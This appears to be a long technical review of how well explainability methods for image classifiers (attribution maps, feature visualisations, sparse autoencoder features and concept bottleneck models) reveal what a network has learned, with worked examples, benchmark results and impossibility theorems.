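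One simple rule is "answer 1 if the large box is present". A more complex one is "if the small box is present, answer 1 only if the large box is too; if there is no small box, answer 0 for A and 1 for B". The benchmark measures the share of total attribution that falls on the objects that decide the answer, and counts more than half as a success.

For simple rules, Integrated Gradients, LRP, Grad-CAM and several other methods succeeded on average, but the input gradient and Guided Backpropagation did not. The input gradient had passed the randomisation tests of 2018, so passing those tests doesn't guarantee that a method will succeed even on simple rules. Even the better methods became less accurate when an irrelevant object appeared in the picture, because some of the attribution moved to that object although the rule hadn't changed.

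Every method did worse on complex rules. With one exception for one rule, no method succeeded on all the combinations. Maps from Integrated Gradients, one of the best methods in the comparison, highlighted nearly every object in the picture regardless of the rule, so a viewer could not tell which rule the network was using. Some of this difficulty comes from the map format itself. Under the complex rule above, the network has to read the letter when the small box is absent, and a map has no pixels to mark for an absent box.

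SMERF's pictures look nothing like photographs, which probably makes the methods score higher than they would on realistic images. When the researchers put the same objects on photographs of baseball stadiums, the methods did even worse in the worst cases, where every method scored far below half the maximum score, even for simple rules.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

People who look for a shortcut in practice usually don't know what it is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted three cues in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. For example, the network had to sort the hand X-rays by age, and only those of children who had not reached puberty had the tag.

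To confirm that a network relied on a cue, the researchers added the cue to pictures from other classes and counted how often the network's answer switched to the cue's class. They kept networks that switched more than 85% of the time and compared them with normal networks that switched less than 10% of the time. They tested four attribution methods: the input gradient, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture.

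The maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture and the network relied on it. On hand X-rays, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81. The blurred background was much harder to detect, even for someone who knew to look for it. If a user looked only at pictures without the cue, the maps gave no sign that the network depended on one. A hospital that has never seen the tagged X-rays is in this position, since its pictures contain no tag to highlight.

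A more serious fault was that some maps highlighted the tag even when the network ignored it. The researchers also added the tag to pictures given to normal networks, which did not use it. On dog photographs, input gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 to the ideal tag map when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not. For Integrated Gradients, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77. A highlighted tag in these maps was therefore almost no evidence that the network was using it.

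The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not clearly reject the faulty classifiers, whichever kind of explanation they saw. With a warning, only those who saw results from TCAV, which tests a concept chosen by the user, rejected them. TCAV also led to fewer false alarms.

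*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well all types of explanation detect shortcuts that the user doesn't know about, and argues that some may be effective after all.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

The most direct challenge to the story of the horses and the copyright tag is *Feature salience*, published in February 2026 by Clark, Oliveira and colleagues. They made three training sets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded set, 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures had a translucent watermark near the top. In the balanced set, half of each had it, and in the third set, none did. The researchers divided the data in five different ways and trained five networks on each division of each set.

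The networks trained on the confounded set learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 92.3 out of 100 on new pictures with the same pattern of watermarks, but it fell to 79.0 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The networks trained on the balanced set had AUCs between 88.6 and 89.2 on all three kinds of test pictures.

If attribution maps show what a network has learned, they should give the watermark much more importance in the confounded networks than in the balanced ones. To measure this, Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test picture, one with the watermark and one without, and calculated

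relative importance = average importance of a watermark pixel / average importance of any pixel

A value of 2 means that pixels in the watermark received twice the average. They tested five methods: Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP (a fast approximation of Shapley values), two versions of LRP, and Deconvolution, which Zeiler and Fergus used to trace activations back to the photograph. For comparison, they ran an edge filter that has no access to the network. These are the averages for dog pictures with the watermark:

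| Method | Trained on confounded set | Trained on balanced set | Trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.36 | 1.21 | 1.72 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.80 | 1.64 | 2.31 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.79 | 1.63 | 2.26 |
| LRP, ε version | 1.84 | 1.65 | 2.17 |
| LRP, αβ version | 1.94 | 1.62 | 2.87 |
| Edge filter | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 |

The maps highlighted the watermark in every case, and most strongly for networks trained on images without watermarks. Without the watermark, the same area scored only about 1.0 to 1.2.

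Clark and colleagues summarised this with R², the share of the variation in relative importance that a factor accounts for. Whether the picture contained a watermark accounted for 45% to 67%, depending on the method. Whether the network came from the confounded or the balanced set accounted for only 2% or 3%. That small difference was in the expected direction and statistically very clear, so the maps do contain a trace of what the network learned, but nobody could see it by looking at one. (The 3% applies only to these two training sets. With the networks trained without watermarks included, the training set accounted for 8% to 31%, mostly because those networks' maps gave the unfamiliar watermark even more importance.)

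The researchers explain the pattern by salience: the maps respond to whatever stands out in the picture. To find out what makes a watermark stand out, they reversed the brightness values so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The networks were just as accurate, but Gradient SHAP and the ε version of LRP now gave the area less importance when the watermark was added. This makes sense for methods that multiply by the pixel's value, because a bright watermark now has values close to zero. Deconvolution and the αβ version of LRP still gave the area more importance when the watermark was added, which suggests that they respond to the watermark's edges.

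A second experiment gave similar results without a watermark. The researchers darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The networks learned this shortcut even more thoroughly, and AUROC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 on balanced pictures. But for every method except Deconvolution, the importance of lightness depended mainly on how bright the test picture was, regardless of which set the network had trained on.

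### What remains of the horse and the tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues found the copyright tag because LRP highlighted it in pictures of horses. The watermark experiment suggests that LRP might have highlighted a conspicuous tag even if the classifier had ignored it. The conclusion that the classifier relied on the tag is still sound, because it is based on the researchers' edits to the pictures, not on the maps.

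Salience can't be the whole explanation either. In the same study, LRP maps of a deep network were highest on the horse and rider, although the tag was just as visible. Hinns and Martens also found that a watermark's average importance rank rose steeply as more zebra pictures in the training set carried one. They averaged attributions over many pictures and compared named parts, which may reveal a difference too small to see in a single map.

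Clark and colleagues also discarded the signs of the attributions before measuring them, to get a general measure of importance. This removes the difference between a watermark that counts as evidence for "dog" and one that counts as evidence for no particular class. In 2018, the signs separated trained from random networks for Integrated Gradients, so signed maps might tell the confounded and balanced networks apart better. The study used one type of small network with three convolutional layers, default settings for every method, and a large watermark that covered about 12% of the picture. It did not include Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME, or any vision transformers.

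Highlighting the watermark may be correct in some cases. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.7, of which 0.4 comes from a dog's fur and 0.3 from the watermark on top of it. A network trained on balanced pictures could classify pictures more accurately by estimating the watermark's brightness from nearby pixels and subtracting it. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor, because it helps to cancel noise but carries no information about the label. Watermarks also disturbed the networks trained without them, whose AUROC fell from 89.8 to 87.1 on the balanced test pictures. A map that highlights the watermark for these networks could be faithful to their computation and still mislead anyone looking for shortcuts.

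Clark and colleagues accept that networks can use suppressors. They doubt that this explains their results, because if it did, the balanced networks' maps should have given the watermark more importance than the maps of networks that had never learned to subtract it. But they did not compare the maps with how much the watermark changed each network's score on each picture. The experiment therefore shows that these maps are poor detectors of shortcuts, but it can't fully settle whether the maps are unfaithful or people misread faithful maps.

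### Deletion and insertion scores

Researchers rarely know the right map for a real classifier, so most comparisons of methods use scores that don't require one. To calculate a deletion score, a program removes pixels from the photograph, from most to least important according to the map, and records the classifier's confidence after each removal. The score is the area under the resulting curve. A low score is good, because removing the pixels that matter should make confidence drop sharply. For an insertion score, the program starts with a blank or blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high score is good.

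Suppose a photograph has three regions and the classifier's confidence is 0.9. When the program removes the regions in the order given by one map, confidence falls to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. With another map's order, it falls to 0.8, 0.4 and then 0. The areas under the two confidence curves are about 0.28 and 0.55, so the first map has the better deletion score because its area is smaller.

The same map can do well on one score and poorly on the other. If a photograph clearly shows two dogs and a map marks only one, restoring that dog may be enough to bring the confidence back, which gives the map a good insertion score. Deleting that dog changes little because the other remains, so the deletion score is poor. Removing pixels also creates pictures unlike anything in the training data, so confidence may drop because of the hole rather than the loss of what was there. Marking suppressors also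 improves both scores, since removing a suppressor affects the output.

In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues show how much the ranking of methods depends on such choices. They compared 11 methods on a convolutional network (ResNet-50), a vision transformer and CLIP, using ImageNet and ten collections of medical images. On the vision transformer, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score for ImageNet photographs, 0.525, but its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.138, twice that of a variant of Integrated Gradients. Grad-CAM's coarse maps cover the object quickly but also include much that the classifier doesn't need.

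The researchers ranked the methods on six measures, including insertion, deletion and stability when the picture changes slightly, and averaged the ranks. Some of the results, where 1 is the best possible average and 11 the worst, were:

| Method | ResNet-50, photographs | ResNet-50, CT scans | Transformer, photographs | Transformer, CT scans | CLIP, photographs | CLIP, CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
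| Grad-CAM | 2.67 | 7.78 | 2.17 | 4.00 | 6.17 | 4.22 |
| SmoothGrad | 4.50 | 5.78 | 4.50 | 7.33 | 2.83 | 7.56 |
| Occlusion | 4.00 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 6.67 | 5.33 | 4.44 |
| Integrated Gradients | 5.50 | 6.06 | 6.67 | 6.17 | 5.67 | 6.50 |

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM did well with photographs but was among the worst-ranked methods for CT scans, so a hospital couldn't rely on the photograph results to choose a method. Across all the datasets, SmoothGrad ranked first on ResNet-50, Grad-CAM on the transformer and occlusion on CLIP. The transformer and CLIP have the same basic design but were trained differently, so knowing the type of network isn't enough to pick a method.

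Many of the averages are also close to 6, the average that random ranking would give. The comparison included a deliberately poor version of Integrated Gradients that follows random paths from the baseline to the image. On CT scans with ResNet-50 it averaged 6.50, better than both Grad-CAM and occlusion. Either those two methods are nearly useless there, or the scores don't measure how good a map is. Kowsar and colleagues used small medical images that they had enlarged, and only those the classifier got right, so these rankings may not hold for full-size scans or for the errors that doctors most want to understand.

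### The dead salmon and the right control

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested so many spots that some passed by chance. For example, about 50 of 1,000 spots would pass by chance at a 5% threshold.

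*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem, because attribution maps, sparse autoencoders and other methods can all give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Its own experiment used a language model with random weights, so the model had learned nothing about film reviews. Parts of its activations still correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on those activations did better than expected.

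The paper proposes repeating every analysis on a network of the same design with random weights, and reporting only what goes beyond that result. The 2018 test, originally a way of approving methods, thus becomes a control for each finding. A researcher who says that a network recognises horses by their manes would have to show that the mane stands out more in the trained network's maps than in a random network's. The comparison takes little extra work, since a random network needs no training, and it would have immediately shown the problem with the Guided Backpropagation maps.

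*The Dead Salmons* calls comparison with a random network a low bar, though. It shows whether training made a difference, but not whether the network relies on a particular shortcut. The proper control for a claim that a network relies on a watermark is a network trained on the same photographs with the watermark spread evenly. Clark and colleagues used this control, and their five methods could barely distinguish the two networks. Such a control is often unavailable outside an experiment, because a hospital, for example, would already have to know the shortcut to create one.

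Even a good control can't guarantee a single right explanation. Researchers have made small changes to pictures that alter the attribution map in almost any way they choose while leaving the classifier's output the same. Their paper describes this as a failure of identifiability, meaning that the observations don't determine which explanation is correct.

An experiment could still settle whether maps reveal shortcuts well enough to be useful. Researchers would train many networks that rely on a cue to different degrees, and measure each network's reliance by adding the cue to pictures and recording how far the score moves. The cue would have to be no more conspicuous than its surroundings, so that an edge filter couldn't find it. Analysts who didn't know the cue would then use each network's signed maps to say which networks had a shortcut and what it was. If a method's maps let them do this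 for both convolutional networks and vision transformers, with few false alarms on networks that ignore the cue, the maps would show what a model has learned. If the analysts did no better than with maps from an edge filter or a random network, researchers could treat a highlighted region only as a suggestion about what to edit next.

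## Could a better attribution method succeed? What has been proved

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves a limit on all attribution methods that satisfy the completeness and linearity axioms, a large family that includes Integrated Gradients and SHAP. For any such method, there are classifiers for which its attributions are no better than guessing at showing how the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. Replacing the methods that did badly in those experiments with a new formula that satisfies both axioms would therefore not remove this limit.

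### Three classifiers with one pixel

Three tiny classifiers are enough to see the problem. Each computes its score from the brightness t of a single pixel:

- A(t) = min(2t, 1)
- B(t) = t
- C(t) = |2t − 1|

Suppose the pixel has brightness 1 in the picture and the baseline is black, with brightness 0.

| Classifier | Score at 0 (baseline) | Score at 0.9 | Score at 1 (picture) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
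| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |

When a picture has only one pixel, a complete method must assign that pixel the whole difference between the picture's score and the baseline's, so every complete method produces the attributions in the last column.

Suppose the pixel dims slightly, from 1 to 0.9. A's score stays the same, because it levelled off at a brightness of 0.5. B's score falls by 0.1 and C's by 0.2. A and B have the same attribution, although A's score doesn't change and B's does. C's score changes most, but its attribution is zero. The attributions correctly give the difference in score between this picture and a black one, but they can't be used to predict how the score responds to small changes in the picture.

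### The theorem and its proof

To state this as a theorem, imagine an analyst with a rule for turning attributions into a yes or no answer to the question "does the score change if this pixel changes slightly?" The rule might be "yes if the attribution is above 0.5", or something much more elaborate that involves chance. Its sensitivity is the probability of answering yes when yes is correct, and its specificity is the probability of answering no when no is correct. Both figures are for whichever classifier the rule handles worst. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

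specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

An analyst who ignores the picture and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, which already reaches this limit.

Classifiers A and B illustrate the main idea of the proof. Let p be the probability that the rule outputs yes when the attribution is 1. The rule is right about B with probability p and about A with probability 1 − p. The worst-case sensitivity therefore can't exceed p and the worst-case specificity can't exceed 1 − p, so their sum can't exceed 1. No rule can do better, because the attribution is 1 for both classifiers.

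In a picture with many pixels, completeness fixes only the total of the attributions. But if a classifier adds up a separate function of each pixel, linearity lets an analyst work out the attributions for each function separately and add them. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, show that if the method is also complete and gives zero to any pixel the classifier ignores, each pixel must receive its function's value in the picture minus that function's value at the baseline. Someone can then produce any attribution they like by changing each function somewhere between the baseline and the picture, without changing its behaviour near the picture.

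The proof therefore requires that the baseline lie outside the range of changes that the question is about, and that the class of models be varied enough to contain such bent functions. Neural networks meet the second condition because a network that sets negative values to zero can compute A, B or C exactly with one or two units.

The theorem is about what a person can infer from the attributions of a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Some later papers misdescribe it. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that it proves the two axioms cannot coexist, but Integrated Gradients satisfies both. Sarpong and Commey write that it proves no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

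### Where attributions still work

The theorem describes the worst case over a class of models. It doesn't show that networks trained on photographs behave like A or C, and a rule that fails on those two could still do well on most real classifiers.

Linear models escape the problem. If a classifier's score is a straight-line function of each pixel, its slope is the same everywhere, so the attribution divided by the pixel's distance from the baseline gives the slope near the picture too. Taimeskhanov and Garreau work out how far this extends. For a smooth model F, any method that satisfies completeness and linearity, and gives zero to ignored pixels, produces

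attribution of pixel i = ∂F/∂xᵢ × (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) + remainder

where the gradient can come from any chosen point, including the picture x, and x′ is the baseline. In the example, the first term is 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C, and the remainders are 1, 0 and −2. Under a further condition, that a small change to the model can't change the attributions much, the size of the remainder is at most

L × d × M / 2

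where M is the model's greatest curvature, d is the number of inputs, and L measures how strongly the method reacts to changes in the model. When M is zero the remainder disappears. This is less reassuring for photographs, since d is 150,528 for the network that Zeiler and Fergus described, so the bound permits a large remainder unless the network is almost perfectly straight.

Limiting how fast the score can change isn't enough either, since none of the three classifiers has a slope steeper than 2. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) reports separate counterexamples in which SHAP misleads people about models with such a limit.

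The theorem doesn't cover the input gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Its values of 0, 1 and 2 are correct for very small changes but not for larger ones. Going by C's gradient of 2, blacking out the pixel would lower the score by two points, but the score would end up where it started. Occlusion isn't complete in general either, but for a single pixel it gives 1, 1 and 0, as the complete methods do, so avoiding the axiom doesn't solve the problem.

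A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), argues that explanation techniques have useful guarantees only in simple settings, where hardly anyone needs an explanation. It compares this with earlier research on clustering, where the guarantees required assumptions so strong that anyone could have seen the clusters by looking at the data. This criticism seems fair for the linear case.

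### Real networks, and the trouble with single pixels

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the same difficulty arises in trained networks by comparing the behavior inferred from attributions with the networks' actual behavior. On images, every method they tested did about as well as guessing, which makes it harder to dismiss A and C as mathematical curiosities.

The choice of features may partly explain this. Bilodeau and colleagues treated single pixels as features, and one pixel among thousands rarely changes a score noticeably by itself. People who look at a heatmap usually want to know about larger regions, such as an ear or a watermark.

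A more basic problem is that giving each pixel its own number cannot describe some classifiers exactly. Suppose a classifier's score is x₁x₂, which is 1 when both pixels are lit and 0 otherwise. An explanation gives the pixels contributions of a₁ and a₂. Lighting either pixel alone adds nothing to the score and lighting both adds 1, so the explanation's errors are |a₁|, |a₂| and |1 − a₁ − a₂|. These errors total at least 1 for any choice of a₁ and a₂. Assigning a single contribution of 1 to the pair, with none to either pixel alone, gives no error.

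In *Sum-of-Parts*, You, Qu and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this for classifiers that add up one contribution per feature. For scores made of two overlapping products, they prove a lower limit on the total error, and their calculations show it growing exponentially with the number of features. Some of that growth occurs only because they add up the errors over every possible set of features, and the number of sets doubles with each new feature. Contributions from groups of features can bring the error to zero, but only if the groups match the combinations in the score, which are what the user of a real network is trying to find out.

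The Bilodeau theorem still applies to groups of pixels, though. A, B and C work as before if t stands for the brightness of a whole patch instead of one pixel.

### Explanations that tell people what to change

Someone whose photograph a classifier has rejected may want to know what to change to get it accepted, rather than how the score divides up. Researchers call this recourse. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) proves a limit that applies to every attribution method, whether or not it satisfies any axioms.

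Fokkema and colleagues consider two requirements for an attribution method. The method provides recourse if, whenever a good enough result is within the user's reach, changing the input in the direction the attribution indicates can produce one. It is robust if its attributions vary continuously with the input, so that nearly identical inputs get nearly identical explanations. They show that, under mild conditions on what users want and can do, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method meets both requirements.

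The function x² is complicated enough for this. Suppose a user wants to raise x² by at least 1 and can move x by at most 2 in either direction. If x is below −0.75, only moving left works, so the attribution must be negative. If x is above 0.75, only moving right works, so it must be positive. In between, both directions work, so either sign is acceptable. A continuous attribution that is negative on one side and positive on the other must be zero somewhere between them, and at that point the user can't learn from it which way to move, although either direction would work.

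Their example with images comes from van Erven's attempts to get a new card for the Dutch railways, which kept rejecting his photograph. He never found out why. In the simplified version, a program squares the difference between the average brightness of the person and that of the background, and rejects the photograph if the result is too small. The researchers computed maps for two rejected photographs. For one, LIME with its default settings and the gradient-based methods (here including Integrated Gradients) indicated a change that would help, while SHAP and a version of LIME with hand-drawn regions did not. For the other, every map was flat. The gradient of a squared difference is zero when the two averages are equal, and in that case the user could either lighten or darken the background.

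One remedy is to list both options. Fokkema and colleagues suggest explanations that give a set of directions, which makes continuity easier to achieve. They would put recourse ahead of robustness if a user must have a single answer. Some simple models can satisfy both requirements. For example, the two are compatible when the accepted inputs form a convex region, because every rejected input then has a unique nearest accepted one. Counterfactual explanations, which describe an altered input that would get a different answer, face the same conflict between recourse and robustness. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) adds that several desirable axioms for these explanations are incompatible, and that each compatible set of axioms leads to a different kind of counterfactual.

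### Stability when a classifier is retrained

Caraker and colleagues prove a related result about retraining, and checked the core of it in Lean, a proof-checking language. When features are correlated, no ranking of them can have all three of these properties: it is faithful to the model, it stays the same when someone retrains the model with a different random seed, and it puts every feature in order. Suppose two features carry almost the same information, and one round of training produces a model that relies more on the first while another produces one that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking would put the first feature higher for one model and the second higher for the other, so it would change with retraining.

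In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models reduced the reversals to below 1%, but the averaged rankings reported ties between interchangeable features. Most of their evidence comes from tabular data. The theorem is also relevant to images, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. It matters less to someone investigating one particular classifier, because if two networks rely on different pixels, their explanations should differ.

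### Choosing the question and asking the classifier

Linear models cause no trouble for the question about small changes, but they can mislead people who have a different question. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give an example with a label Y and two inputs, where x₁ = Y − x₂ and x₂ is unrelated to Y. The best model is x₁ + x₂, which recovers Y exactly. Its weight of 1 on x₂ correctly describes the effect of changing x₂ while x₁ stays fixed. But people looking for shortcuts often read an attribution as evidence that the input is associated with the label, and here that reading is wrong. The input x₂ is a suppressor, like the watermark that a network might learn to subtract. Haufe and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the problem before they design a method, and point out that models built to be readable have the same difficulty.

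Bilodeau and colleagues draw a similar lesson and suggest that once the question is precise, the analyst can often answer it by changing the input and running the classifier again. For A, B and C, running each classifier at brightnesses of 1 and 0.9 gives the answer that no complete attribution can. Audits test deployed systems in much the same way, though usually to learn about groups of people instead of one picture.

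The amount of computation needed depends on the question. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether any combined change to several pixels would raise a score by a certain amount, and the changes that would do so take up 40% of the allowed range for each pixel. A random change to d pixels then succeeds with probability 0.4 to the power d. For a 90% chance of finding a change that works, the analyst needs 5 attempts for one pixel, about 22,000 for ten and about 209 million for twenty. A computer that processes 570 pictures a second, the speed Brendel and Bethge reported for ResNet-50, would need about 39 seconds for ten pixels, four days for twenty and more than a century for thirty, so searching a whole photograph this way is infeasible.

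Using a few large patches instead of pixels makes the search manageable, but the analyst still has to decide what replaces each patch, as with occlusion. Testing one specific edit takes far less computation. For example, comparing the score for a horse picture with and without its copyright tag takes two runs, but someone must already suspect that the tag affects the score.

Agreement among attribution methods cannot replace such a test. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions from SHAP, Integrated Gradients and simpler methods with the measured effects of directly changing sparse autoencoder features, in a system that judges the sentiment of text. The methods' agreement with one another did not predict their agreement with the measured effects. The attributions did well above chance at detecting sentiment that the researchers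 had inserted, but failed to locate where the researchers had deleted it.

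## Do named features and concepts mean what their names say?

Feature inspection and concept bottleneck models both describe a classifier in words, such as "stripes" or "black wings". Each word stands for a number inside the network. In feature inspection, someone chooses the word after looking at images that raise the number, while in a concept bottleneck model, the number is trained to match human labels. If the number for "black wings" also depends on the bird's head, a reader will misunderstand the explanation even if every later calculation is exact.

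### Feature visualisations made to order

A feature visualisation is an image that a program has adjusted until it strongly activates one unit. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed that whoever builds the network can decide in advance what that image will show. They added circuits that tell photographs apart from the artificial images that occur during the optimisation. Suppose a unit's output is

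n × (response to dogs) + (1 − n) × (response to flowers)

where n is 1 for photographs and 0 for artificial images. The unit detects dogs in every photograph, but the optimisation starts from noise, where n is 0, and so it produces flowers. The network classifies photographs exactly as it did before.

This trick needs a dishonest builder, but Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process feature visualisations very differently from photographs, so a visualisation may not show what activates the unit in normal use. They proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very small class of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. Looking at the photographs that activate the unit most would expose the trick in the example, since they would all show dogs. But this check would miss anything else the unit may respond to in the many photographs that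 activate it moderately.

### Autoencoder features and human labels

People usually name the features of a sparse autoencoder by looking at the pictures that activate them most strongly, too. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compared features with labels people had already given the pictures. The researchers trained four types of autoencoder, with 128 to 4,096 features, on image representations from CLIP and DINOv2. The pictures came from CUB, which has labels for 312 bird attributes, and COCO, which has labels for 80 kinds of object.

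For each attribute, a program looks for the feature that is active in the right photographs, using the score

F₁ = 2 × (photographs with both) / (photographs with the feature active + photographs with the attribute)

Suppose 100 photographs show a striped breast, and a feature is active in 80 photographs, 40 of which show a striped breast. The score is 80/180, or 0.44. Autoencoders often split one concept between several features, so the program can combine up to three features and count the group as active when any of them is. If a second feature is active in 50 other photographs, 40 of which show a striped breast, the group scores 160/230, or 0.70.

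A large enough pool of features will contain some good matches by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder with random weights. The trained autoencoders did clearly better than this control, so their features carry some of the information in the human labels. But the trained autoencoders still did much worse than simple classifiers trained to predict each attribute from the same image descriptions.

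Individual matches between features and names could be misleading. The four pictures that most strongly activated a "sports ball" feature all involved tennis, but one had no visible ball. For "orange upperparts", three of the top four birds were orange underneath instead. None of the top four birds for "purple underparts" had purple underparts.

To find out whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one or removing an umbrella from a street scene. They kept 2,933 pairs of bird pictures and 2,534 pairs of scenes, and calculated

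score = Δadd − Δrem

Δadd is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, counting 1 when a feature switches on and −1 when it switches off. Δrem is the same average for the removed attribute. Trained autoencoders scored well above untrained ones, which scored near zero. But among autoencoders of the common top-k type trained on CLIP's descriptions of birds, larger ones matched the labels better and responded worse to the edits. Some of their features probably track things that usually accompany an attribute.

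The edits also affected features they should not have changed. On average, the groups matched to other attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. One unwanted change in five is a lot for someone relying on a single explanation, though Klotz and colleagues consider these rates low. Faulty edits may account for some of the changes, since reviewers in a blind check rejected 10.7% of bird pairs that had passed the automatic filter.

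Researchers don't agree on how to measure interpretability. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained 27 combinations of autoencoder, image model and dataset. All reconstructed the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variance. A language model then guessed each feature's meaning from captions of picture patches and used the guess to predict how strongly the feature would respond to patches of other pictures. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43.

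These correlations were not strongly related to the other measures in use, such as reconstruction quality. Captions lose visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captions. The evidence that the method agrees with people comes from two features and 14 pictures, where the correlation was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

### Do they beat plain neurons?

No one can yet say with confidence that autoencoder features in vision models are better named than the network's own neurons. Neither study tested plain neurons. Chiaburu and colleagues cite research on language and protein models that found autoencoder features easier to interpret than neurons, and other research that found the features fragile and unstable.

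Pach and colleagues concluded that autoencoders learn features with a single meaning. They used a "monosemanticity score", which measures how similar the pictures that activate a feature are to each other, and checked it against people's judgments. But Klotz and colleagues found that the average score hardly differed between trained autoencoders, untrained ones and random activations. The score was not designed to rate a whole autoencoder, so this finding weakens the conclusion but doesn't refute it.

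Recent work on language models makes the missing comparison more important. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who earlier worked on *Curve Circuits*, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if you count positive and negative activations separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

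If the same holds for vision, researchers could read many features directly from the network's units and avoid the errors that a second network adds. Bau and colleagues' comparison of units with random mixtures and OpenAI's study of CLIP suggest that it might. However, a unit that responds to cats in some photographs and cars in others could fit Anthropic's description and still have no good one-word name. Researchers could do much to settle the question by applying Klotz and colleagues' labels and edited pictures to CLIP's internal units and comparing the results with those from an autoencoder of the same size.

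### How a wing-colour score can carry the species

Concept bottleneck models seem safer, because training ties each score to a human label. But a score can agree with its label and still carry extra information. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from blackbirds, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "black wings":

| Bird | True value | Model's score | Rounded score |
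|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Blackbird | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

The concept predictions are 100% accurate after rounding. Both birds have black wings, so the true concept can't distinguish them, but the label predictor can always be right by predicting "crow" whenever the concept score is above 0.85. A user reading the explanation would think the model had recognised a crow by its black wings.

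Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this kind of leakage as

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's version of it, Y is the label, and I measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the true concept gives 0 bits of information about the species and the score gives 1 bit. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

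Leakage can cause a correct intervention to produce a wrong answer. If a user confirms that a blackbird's wings are black and raises the score for black wings from 0.75 to 1, the model changes its answer to "crow".

Rounding the scores before they reach the label predictor removes the leak in this example, and the drop in accuracy shows how much the model depended on the leak. Another test is to replace or shuffle the concepts' names and labels. If accuracy hardly changes, it did not depend on the names. Tapli and colleagues found this when they gave linear models random strings and terms from Roman law. They acknowledge that their own non-linear design, when trained to imitate an opaque model, still needs testing for leakage.

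Shuffling concept labels can fail to show whether a network has learned the named concepts when every picture of a species has the same labels, as in the standard bird benchmark. If researchers swapped labels between whole species, giving crows the labels for robins, a network that recognised crows could learn the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones.

### Where the accuracy comes from on CUB

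The original CUB dataset records what one online worker saw in each photograph. Koh and colleagues reduced these records to 112 concepts and took a majority vote for each species, so every bird of a species has the same label for leg colour, even when its legs are hidden. A model could therefore get every concept right by recognising the species and predicting the labels that go with it, without examining any of the named parts.

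*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) found that the species labels agree with the workers' records for only about 82% of picture-concept pairs. A model that correctly reported what was visible in each photograph would therefore score about 82% on the benchmark. Park's model scores 96.1%, and much of the difference probably comes from recognising the species. Park uses yes-or-no concepts and reports no leakage, but Saralajew and colleagues point out that a list of yes-or-no answers can still identify the species under species labels.

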